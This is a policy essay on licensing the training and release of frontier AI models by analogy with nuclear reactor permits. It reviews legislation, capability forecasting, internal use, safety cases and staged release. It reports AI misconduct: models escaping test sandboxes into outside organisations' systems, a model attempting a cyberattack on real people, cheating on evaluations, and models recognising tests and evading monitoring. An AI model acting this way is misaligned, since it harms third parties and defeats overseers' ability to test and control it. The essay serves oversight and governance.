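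Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed licensing by an independent oversight body in 2023. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would instead set up an evaluation program in the Energy Department and forbid companies to deploy the most advanced models without taking part. Violators would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The government could demand a model's weights and training data for its tests, but the bill does not require a model to pass them before release. The department would use what it learned to propose a permanent oversight system to Congress.

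The executive branch has relied on voluntary measures. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (EY, *Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026). The order led to a testing framework that officials reviewed with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August. According to Goryachev's *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026), companies can submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before public release. Thirty days may be enough to find some serious problems, but a company can skip the tests or release the model regardless of the results.

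The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document, which Trump called "morally binding." It calls for four layers of checks, including reviews by outside evaluators and independent board-level oversight, but a company that failed a check could still release its model. It also allows for future legislation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start." Trump also plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

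The main AI safety bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would require outside evaluators to assess companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk, and would set standards for the evaluators. It would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53.

In October, Politico published a draft of an alternative that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape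 from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

Anthropic's draft also requires outside evaluators. The developer could pay them, provided the fee did not depend on their findings. Evaluators who discovered an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would impose standards. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects that evaluators would then compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape their developer's control.

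In reactor licensing, a company has to show that its reactor is safe before it can operate it. Anthropic's draft would reverse that burden of proof by letting a developer release a model unless the government proved it was dangerous. The draft also requires the risk to be imminent, which would make it very hard to stop a training run, since an unfinished model rarely poses an immediate threat.

The draft also differs from the Fermi case in how it treats the developer's losses. In that case, the government and the company agreed that the AEC could not consider the money already spent on the plant. Hashim reports that Anthropic's draft would require the court to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that it does not tell the court to weigh the harm from leaving the model available. A judge would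 probably consider that anyway, because the government would have to prove the danger to win. But the draft would explicitly make the harm from blocking a model part of the decision, whereas Justice Douglas feared that the developer's losses would influence the decision without being acknowledged.

There is a reasonable case for involving a court, because an administration could use a power to block models to punish a company it disliked. Hashim attributes the draft partly to Anthropic's bad experience with the executive branch. A licensing law could guard against such punishment by letting a company appeal a refusal, without making the government prove its case before acting. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the wording on state laws, and its head of federal affairs suggested that future proposals would address some of the other complaints.

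The table compares these measures as of December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Before or during training | Before release | Can an authority say no? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | Security, shutdown ability and safety plan | Risk assessment and safeguards, also required before most internal use | Only by going to court |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Not enacted | No separate approval | Compulsory federal evaluation | Yes, if the company refuses to take part, but not because of a poor result |
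| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force; the code is voluntary | Notification, sometimes before training ends | Report on the model's risks, normally by release | Yes, but usually after release |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Published safety plan, not tied to a training run | Published report by release | No |
| Federal testing framework | Voluntary | None | Optional tests up to 30 days before | No |
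| White House Accord | Voluntary | General controls and audits, not tied to a stage | The same controls and audits | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Before Congress | Outside evaluation of company practices | Outside evaluation of models | Critics say it would make blocking a model easier than Anthropic's draft would |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Under revision | No approval of training | Outside evaluation | Only a court, if the government proves an imminent catastrophic risk |

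## What a permit before training could settle

None of the measures in force or before Congress would require a developer to get permission to train a model. The closest working example of such a requirement is the reactor construction permit. The four findings required for the permit, listed in section 50.35 of the reactor rules, are general enough to turn into questions about a training run.

| Finding for a construction permit | Question for a training permit |
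|---|---|
| The company has described the design and the main features that protect the public. | Has the developer described the planned model and training run, and the measures that will protect the weights, limit access and let staff stop the run? |
| The missing information can reasonably wait, and the company will supply it later. | What can nobody know until the model exists, and when will the developer report it? |
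| A research program will address any unproven safety features. | Is there a credible plan to test each safeguard that has not yet been shown to work? |
| There is reasonable assurance that answers will come before construction ends, and that the plant can run at the site without undue risk. | Is there reasonable assurance that answers will come before anyone relies on the safeguards, and that the developer can train and use the model at its own facilities without undue risk? |

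A developer can easily supply most of the description, because it has to choose its chips, data and methods before it starts. The missing information is a bigger problem, because a developer has much less control over a model's abilities than an engineer has over what a pump will do, even when the pump's design is left for later. The developer often has to train the model to find out what it can do. Belfield accepts this, and favors computing-power thresholds as a stand-in because people often discover a model's abilities only after training, or even after release. A training permit would therefore depend on a prediction about the finished model as well as one that safety research will succeed.

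Questions also have to be answered sooner for an AI model than for a reactor, because a useful checkpoint from partway through training can already do harm, unlike a plant without fuel.

The rule, in the text that FindLaw reproduces, also lets a company submit its final safety report in portions, which the regulator can evaluate as they arrive. This would suit AI well, because a developer could submit test results from checkpoints in the same way, leaving less to review at the end.

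### An illustrative permit

The application below and its figures are imaginary. A developer has released a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The developer now wants to train a successor with six times as many operations.

| Part of the application | What the developer states | What the regulator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | At most 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, including post-training, at two named data centers | Approve this as a ceiling |
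| Expected abilities | Forecast scores on 40 tests, such as 62 to 70 percent on a set of long programming tasks, up from 48 percent | Accept the forecasts for later comparison, without approving the abilities |
| Security | An isolated network, and two people's consent for any copying of weights | Approve it, or refuse the permit until outside testers fail to break in |
| First open question | Can the model find and exploit unknown software flaws without help? | Defer it to the review before internal use |
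| Second open question | Will monitoring software notice if the model works around its restrictions? | Defer it, if the research plan is sound |
| Research | Staff will hide 500 forbidden actions in records of the model's work, and the monitor must catch 95 percent | Approve the plan or ask for a harder test |
| Expiry | Twelve months after the permit begins | Approve it, and extend it only for good cause |
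| Interim reviews | After a third of pre-training, at the end of pre-training, and before internal use | Approve the dates and name the results that would stop the run |
| Release | No request yet | Defer it, and state that the permit gives no right to release |

A regulator could refuse a permit on several grounds that require little foresight. Testers might break into the developer's network. The developer might have no plan for answering a question it has itself identified, or be unable to show that it can stop the training run and secure the unfinished weights.

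Refusing a permit because the model might become too capable is harder to justify, but the previous model could provide evidence. If that model already gave untrained people substantial help with a biological weapon, and its safeguards failed in tests, the regulator would only need to assume that a successor trained with six times as much computing power would be at least as capable. If the previous model showed no such ability, the evidence for a refusal would be much weaker.

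The interim reviews work much like those in the AEC's staff memo and in Salvador's scheme. If the model scored 75 percent on the programming tasks after a third of pre-training, it would already have exceeded the forecast for the finished version, and the developer would have to pause training and revise its other forecasts. The permit should set the margins in advance, so that nobody argues about them during a pause.

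### How well developers can forecast abilities

Developers are best at predicting training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted curves to models with 4 million to 34 million weights and tested the curves on one with 268 million. Careful tuning mattered more than anything else they varied. They could not find a reliable pattern when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, but the curve was accurate with 256. They warn, however, that small errors compound when researchers extend such curves to larger models. A regulator would need to see the experiments behind a forecast, since two developers could draw equally smooth curves from very different amounts of work.

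Forecasting a model's loss accurately may not be enough to predict what the model can do. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the others it got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or followed no clear pattern. The paper also compared results from two research groups that had used some of the same tasks. On a test of common sense, one group's scores improved steadily with lower loss, while the other group's rose and fell.

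Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got more encouraging results by predicting test scores directly from computing power. The team, at Apple, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion weights. For models trained with a fixed ratio of data to weights, they used this formula:

−log *Q* = *A* / *C*<sup>α</sup>

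*Q* is the share of answers the model gets right, with an adjustment for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests. *C* is the amount of computation used in training, and *A* and α are positive constants estimated separately for each test. As *C* grows, the right-hand side shrinks toward zero and *Q* approaches 1, a perfect score.

The team estimated the constants from smaller runs and then predicted scores for runs up to 6.7 times larger. Across 12 tests, the average error was about 2 percentage points. The error was half a point on a set of science questions but 5.6 points on grade-school math problems.

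The imaginary developer's sixfold increase falls within that range, so its eight-point margin for programming looks reasonable. But Apple's largest runs used about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, roughly 75,000 times fewer than the imaginary model, and its tests covered ordinary knowledge, reasoning, math and coding. Apple also left out scores less than 5 points above chance when it estimated the constants, because they varied too much. This is statistically sound, but it excludes the case that would worry a regulator most, where smaller models show almost no sign of a dangerous ability and the next one has it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists possible sudden changes with scale as one limitation of its own safety argument.

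Forecasts may be more useful once a training run has started. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network to predict a model's future scores by extending a series of earlier results. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for a standard type of curve. A developer could use a method like this at each interim review to update its forecasts with real results from the new model.

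This evidence supports using forecasts to decide when to examine a model more closely, but not treating a low forecast as proof that the model will be harmless, because forecast errors are likely to be largest for abilities that earlier models barely had.

### What post-training and extra computing add

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much post-training adds, using results from about 7,000 models on six tests. For each amount of pre-training computing, it estimated the score that only the best 2 percent of post-trained models would beat. Before post-training, models were already close to that score on tests of knowledge but far below it on difficult math problems and on following instructions.

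The researchers also checked whether estimates from older models held for newer ones. They held well on four of the six tests, where the share of newer models beating the estimate stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 2 percent. On math, the best scores for a given amount of pre-training kept rising over time. The main comparison covered only amounts of computing that both older and newer models had used, so it is a better guide to new methods at a familiar scale than to a training run of record size.

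A ceiling on computing power would therefore not set a fixed limit on a model's abilities. The imaginary developer could finish its run within the ceiling and, a year later, find a post-training method that used little computing but made the model much better at math or programming. The permit should require new tests after a major change in post-training, even one that uses little computing.

The findings also affect the interim review at the end of pre-training. Zhang and colleagues found that a pre-trained model sometimes scored lower than one trained with less computing, whereas the best post-trained scores rose much more consistently with computing. A low score from a pre-trained model could therefore be misleading. Testers should briefly post-train a copy before testing it, because its performance would then be closer to what the developer, or someone who stole the model, could eventually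 achieve.

Users can raise performance further by using more computing on each task, most simply by letting the model try many times. Krajewski and colleagues measured how often at least one of several attempts at a programming problem succeeded. This success rate rose in a regular pattern as the number of attempts increased, and the effect was stronger for models with more training. They fitted a formula to smaller runs with up to 32 attempts and tested it on larger runs and more attempts, where its average error was 2.8 percentage points.

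A permit application could therefore include forecasts for a single attempt at a task and for hundreds of attempts. The forecast for hundreds matters most when success is easy to check, as in breaking into a computer, because an attacker can ignore the failures. The formula does not cover other uses of extra computing, such as longer reasoning before each answer, so the developer would need to forecast the gains from those separately.

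### Risks between training and release

A finished AI model can pose risks before its release, because it is already worth stealing and may already be in use. The Zimmer nuclear plant, by contrast, stood nearly complete for more than a year with no danger of a meltdown.

Developers can use a model internally for months before launching it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch. Anthropic staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Internal models often have access to company code, security controls and the systems that train later models. Some employees also use versions that lack the safety filters applied to the public version.

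Other models never reach a release decision. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it trains and tests "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release," including one it calls Model 2. A scheme that required approval only before training and before release would never review Model 2 after training.

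Even testing can cause harm outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then checked its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. According to a letter from Rep. Casar's office, OpenAI quarantined the internal research model at the center of its incident and postponed its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. OpenAI was evidently able to wait, at least before the run began. A permit could require such a pause instead of leaving the decision to the company.

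An unreleased model may also contain information that would be dangerous if misused. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the math behind online encryption. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that the companies discovered the weaknesses during testing and told the US government. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat, but both are hurrying to upgrade their own encryption. Someone who stole such a model might be able to find the same weaknesses before other organizations had upgraded their encryption.

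Developers' security is not yet good enough to rule that out. RAND, a research organization, defines five levels of protection for model weights. In 2024, Belfield wrote that no company met level 3, which is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders but not the most capable governments. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that assessments still put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below that level. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied their practices, said neither company fully met level 3.

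Delaney and colleagues point out that an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a released one whose weights stay on the company's computers. Delaying release therefore need not make theft more likely. But refusing release would not prevent theft, and the public would rely on protections that the regulator might never have reviewed.

Governments have only begun to deal with internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) found that there appeared to be no rules for it. New York has since passed the RAISE Act, which is very similar to California's SB 53. Both laws require developers to report on risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule, but neither sets a minimum standard for safeguards. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds that existing rules don't make clear what developers must disclose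 about internal use.

### Duties that belong in the first permit

Reactor regulators can leave many operating rules for the second license. An AI regulator would have to put several of them in the first:

- **Protection of the weights** must be in place before the first useful checkpoint. It should match what a thief could get from the model after further post-training, since a thief could also remove the model's refusals.
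- **Isolated testing** is necessary for dangerous skills. Outside experts should try to break out of the test environment before the developer puts a capable model in it.
- **Limits on internal use** should cover which systems the model can reach, who can use versions without safety filters and how the company monitors both.
- **A review before internal use** should check the promised research. It would apply even if the developer never planned to release the model.
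- **Incident reports and a power to pause** would let the regulator respond when a model behaved in a way that nobody had forecast.

Power plant licensing is a poor guide to some of these duties, because power plants have no equivalent of an AI model that its developer uses privately for months. Rules for research laboratories are closer, because a laboratory needs controls on its own work whether or not it ever sells anything. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a suggestion by Stix and colleagues to draw on rules for reactor research, dangerous germs and new medical devices when governing the internal use of AI.

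The required level of security would probably be the most contentious condition. If the regulator demanded protection against the most capable governments now, the two companies in Mehta's account would fail, and training at the frontier might stop until they caught up. If it accepted their current security, it would be approving models that a foreign government might steal. It could compromise by permitting more computing power as security improved. The imaginary developer might get permission for the first third of its run, then have to withstand a tougher attack by outside testers before continuing. The early checkpoints would still be exposed, but they would probably be less valuable to a thief.

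Rosen said stronger security could also slow research, because it would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting what employees can see. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, still thought companies should have to do "a lot more."

### The case against a training permit

Opponents could fairly say that a training permit would rest on guesses, because the regulator would have the least evidence when it decided whether the work could go ahead. Officials who feared blame for a disaster might refuse projects because they could imagine a danger, which an applicant cannot easily disprove before the model exists. Others might approve everything for fear of falling behind other countries, and the permit would then add paperwork but little safety.

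A permit would also burden much harmless work. Many training runs fail or produce models only slightly better than the last, and a computing threshold would not exempt them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) judged that the benefits of open models at the frontier likely outweighed their marginal risks. The encryption discoveries are also partly an argument against requiring a permit. The weaknesses had always existed, and because the companies found them before release, they had time to warn the government. A rule that blocked training might have left the weaknesses for someone less cooperative to discover.

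Belfield expected the burden to be small, assuming that companies would carry out frontier runs only once or twice a year. Anthropic's account of its many exploratory models makes that less certain. If each of these models needed its own permit, the regulator could have a long queue of minor variations to review. It would be more practical to approve a developer's facilities and security once, much as an early site permit settles questions for later reactors, and to require a fuller application only for a large increase in computing or a substantially new method.

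These objections are strongest against a permit that depends on the model's predicted abilities. They are much weaker against one that depends mainly on security, containment and the developer's ability to stop a run, because inspectors can check all of these before training begins. Predictions about the model would then affect how strict the precautions should be, but would seldom decide whether the run could go ahead.

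A government could also enforce security without permits, by writing standards into law, inspecting companies and fining those that fell short. For ordinary risks that would probably be enough, and it would avoid leaving chips idle while officials read an application. The argument for a permit is that a fine comes too late if the first clear evidence of bad security is a stolen model. Requiring the developer to pass an inspection before training is worth some delay for the few runs that could produce weights a hostile government would want, but it is hard to justify for other runs.

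## What a license before release could verify

Under a combined license, the NRC judges a reactor's design before construction, so afterward it only has to check that the finished plant matches the design, using the inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC) in the license. A regulator licensing the release of a frontier model would have to wait until after training to judge both the design and whether the finished model matches it, because nobody can judge a model's behavior from its training plans.

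Suppose the imaginary developer with the training permit has finished its run and wants to release the model. Inspectors could check the project against the permit, including how much computing power the developer used and whether it did the research it promised. But the weights that produce the model's behavior were set by training, not specified by engineers, so the inspectors would have no approved design to compare them with.

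### What could stand in for an approved design

As part of the review before release, the regulator could compare the model with the forecasts in its training permit to see whether it was unexpectedly capable. A model that matched its forecasts could still be dangerous, because the forecasts cover its capabilities and are little help in predicting how it will behave.

Some developers also publish long descriptions of how their models should behave. These are the closest thing to a design, but they are written in ordinary language, and training only makes a model more likely to follow them. If a model behaves differently, its developer can't correct the behavior as directly as a builder can move a misplaced cable to match a drawing.

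The list of release requirements in *Certified Safe* could also serve in place of a design, if someone knew which requirements to include. A model that met them all would get a "deployment card" stating where and how the developer could legally use it, along with instructions for keeping it safe afterward.

The software around the model is much easier to inspect than the model itself. Customers reach a hosted model through filters, access controls and monitoring programs, which engineers design like other software. Anthropic, for example, uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It first deployed models with these filters in May 2025, but for the next eleven months the filters did not run on its contractors' conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An inspector could probably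 have found this gap without understanding the model, by listing every route to it and sending a harmless test request through each one.

### Two acceptance criteria

The table sets out two criteria for the imaginary developer in the style of ITAAC. All the figures are illustrative.

| | Security | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Nobody can copy the weights out of the network without a second person's consent. | The model stays within its permissions when it works as an agent. |
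| Check | Inspectors try to copy the weights from every machine that holds them, using every type of staff account. | Testers give the model 3,000 realistic tasks, each with an opportunity to exceed its permissions. |
| Pass | Every attempt without a second approval fails, and security staff get an alert within five minutes. | The model exceeds its permissions in none of the tasks. |

Inspectors could check the security criterion in days, and two teams would probably reach the same answer. If the inspectors got past the control, the developer could fix the fault and the inspectors could try again. A pass would prove only that one control works, because a skilled intruder might find a route that nobody had listed.

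Even wording the behavior criterion is hard. If a user asks a model to repair one file and the model also edits a neighboring file, reasonable reviewers could disagree about whether it exceeded its permissions. Such disagreements came up even at Vogtle, where inspectors mostly looked at physical equipment.

If a model breaks a rule in a fraction *p* of tasks, its chance of passing *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably plausible after a clean result, which is about 3/*n*. For 3,000 tests, that is one task in a thousand. A model that carried out a million tasks a day could pass and still break the rule a thousand times a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would require about three million tests without a failure.

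Even that calculation assumes that the test tasks resemble real work and that the model behaves the same way in both. A reactor cable stays in place after the inspector leaves, but the regulator has to establish separately that a model will behave in real work as it did in testing.

The developer could avoid some of these difficulties by limiting which systems the model can access. A model with no connection to a payment system cannot misuse one, and inspectors can check directly that no connection exists. Such limits turn part of the behavior criterion into a security criterion, but they also make the model less useful.

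### How far to trust the tests

Testers are finding it harder to establish what the best models can do. In June 2026 the evaluation group METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to set a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had previously tested had failed, and METR could not set a limit without more hard tasks. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment on trends and information from Anthropic as well as its own tests.

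Later that month, METR (2026) found that the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, which it defined as exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task did not allow. METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any public model it had run with the same software. A regulator would have to decide how to score cheating before testing began, or the developer could read the same results as a pass and the regulator as a failure. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

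A model may also recognize when its behavior is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use, using 746 records of AI conversations and programming work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies in the main comparison scored higher than its predecessors.

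The study measured whether these models could answer a direct question about somebody else's record. It did not measure how often a model considers the question unprompted, or whether it then acts differently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has published evidence on the first point. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends, in 96 percent of cases.

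*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

That may have been overcautious. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites work suggesting that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. But Hua and colleagues deliberately trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, which showed that the problem is possible. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 openly available models, concludes that safety claims based on standard tests can mislead unless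 they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

On this evidence, a regulator should not assume that every model that recognizes a test behaves better because of it, but a good score does not rule out that a particular model does. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20 percent of cases early in training and 80 percent later. If other models show the same pattern, behavior tests at an early checkpoint could be easier to interpret than tests just before release, though they would cover a less finished model.

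Bad test results are more informative than good ones. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people who had no part in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A developer should therefore not be able to excuse a failed criterion by arguing that the model knew it was in a test.

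### Safety cases and outside reviews

No list of tests covers everything, so a regulator would also need a safety case, a structured argument that connects the tests to a conclusion about risk. Anthropic published a trial version in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible." Anthropic published it with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

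By August 2026 the argument had grown to eight main claims. For example, Anthropic claimed that its models were very unlikely to have severe and widespread misalignment (harmful tendencies it did not intend) that it had missed. It claimed only that its safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if the models were misaligned in this way. This weaker claim can suffice as long as the first is strong, but the first rests partly on tests, and Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

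METR doubted that Anthropic's evidence ruled out misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

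The October review was fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Even so, the review shows why a license would need a clear standard of proof. A regulator deciding whether the risk was probably low could have approved these models, but one that required reasonable assurance from methods capable of finding a serious problem might have refused.

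An approval that depends on a model's limited abilities would also go out of date as soon as better post-training raised them.

METR had much more access for its next reviews, which covered the use of AI to speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Although METR and Anthropic had seen much of the same private evidence, they could not be sure that they agreed about a threshold that Anthropic had set itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative,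 saying that it could help competitors.

A regulator would need to see that material, and the public would have to accept the regulator's decision without seeing the material themselves. The gap between what the regulator and the public can see would be larger than in reactor licensing, where outsiders can at least read the ITAAC notices.

Outside review can also make a developer check its own records more carefully. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models, which it had found by searching about 141,000 test records. In August, while gathering records for METR, staff noticed a group that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search, of roughly 481 million records, that found no other cases as serious. Before issuing a license, a regulator could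 require the developer to search its complete records and explain how it did so.

### Changes after approval

Reactor owners change their plants too. Under section 50.59 of the NRC's rules, an owner can make many changes without the NRC's prior approval if it records why they are safe. It needs a license amendment for changes with a greater effect on safety, such as one that would more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident.

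A similar rule for AI would have to specify which changes need approval, even though their effects are harder to predict. Correcting a spelling mistake in a model's standing instructions should not need approval, but retraining the model to work for days without supervision probably should. A customer might also connect an unchanged model to a hospital's records or a company's bank account without telling the developer, and that could matter more than either of the other changes.

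A regulator could reasonably require new approval when an update substantially increases a model's abilities, weakens a safeguard or gives the model access to a new kind of sensitive system. For other changes, the developer could rerun a fixed set of tests and keep the results for inspectors. The regulator would still have to watch for a series of small updates that together amounted to a new model. It could do this by comparing every update with the version it originally approved, as well as with the previous one.

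This approach works only while the developer controls the model. It fails once people have downloaded the weights, because inspectors could not find every copy. Even a recall of physical goods can come too late. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine that contained a poison used in antifreeze. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve it, but according to *Certified Safe*, more than 100 people had died by the time the agency recovered the last 234 gallons.

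A license to publish weights would therefore have to be stricter than a license to offer the same model through an app, and it should assume that users will remove the safeguards. OpenAI gave METR access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and to what it called a "railfree" version. Testing a version without safeguards is useful for any powerful model, but it should be the main test before a developer publishes weights, because some users will soon have that version.

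### Reviews and release dates

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026. METR published its findings from pre-release tests of Mythos 5 on June 9 and of Mythos 5.1 on September 1, and Mythos 5.2 followed in November. The first two intervals between these dates averaged a little over ten weeks. TerraPower waited about 21 months for its construction permit at Kemmerer after the NRC accepted its application. At Anthropic's pace, a developer would launch about nine models in a single product line in that time.

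The comparison is somewhat unfair to the NRC, which was reviewing a new type of reactor that should run for decades. But it also favors the NRC in one way, because TerraPower's permit covers only construction and the NRC has yet to review the finished plant.

Current outside tests are short enough to fit the release schedule. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR called its assessment preliminary. The federal testing framework allows up to 30 days, but it is voluntary.

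If every version needed a full review, the regulator would either hold up releases for months or approve them without much thought. It could save time by reviewing the developer's security and monitoring once a year and checking mainly what had changed in each new model. The NRC saved effort in a similar way when it reviewed Hermes 2.

A deadline for the agency's decision would need a safe default in case the agency missed it. The 1938 drug law gave the FDA 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and Congress extended this to 180 in 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad. If an AI law treated a missed deadline as approval, a developer could benefit from sending a large, confusing application to a small staff. Treating it as refusal would let an underfunded agency block releases without giving a reason. A short deadline that the agency could extend once, by stating its unanswered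 questions, would limit both problems.

### Gradual access

Operators raise a new reactor's power in steps, and a developer can release a model in a similar way, first to a few hundred testers, then to selected customers and finally to everyone. Staged release produces evidence that laboratory tests cannot. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic in March that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behavior by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

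Real use could also supply about as many tasks as the stricter version of the behavior criterion needs. If a thousand early customers each gave the model 100 tasks a day, they would produce three million in a month. These tasks would be real work, so the model's ability to recognize a test would be less of a problem.

A reactor is less dangerous during its first tests at low power, whereas a model is just as capable with ten users as with ten million. Limiting access to a model reduces the opportunities for harm but not how bad a single case could be. Trusted early users are also unlikely to try to build a weapon, so a month without incidents is weak evidence of how the model would respond to someone who did try. Gradual access therefore works well for finding common failures but poorly for finding rare, very serious ones.

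Gradual access also depends on someone noticing the failures. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) divides AI oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterward. Gradual access relies on monitoring, often by a second AI model that reads the first one's actions and reasoning. AISI's pre-release tests suggest that monitoring is getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

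The regulator should therefore attach conditions to each increase in access, as nuclear regulators do for each increase in reactor power. For example, it could require the imaginary developer's monitor to meet the target in the training permit before the model reaches its first outside customers, and again on new examples before general release. Early users should not get weaker protections just because the developer trusts them, as happened with the contractors at Anthropic.

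### Would an authority refuse a finished model?

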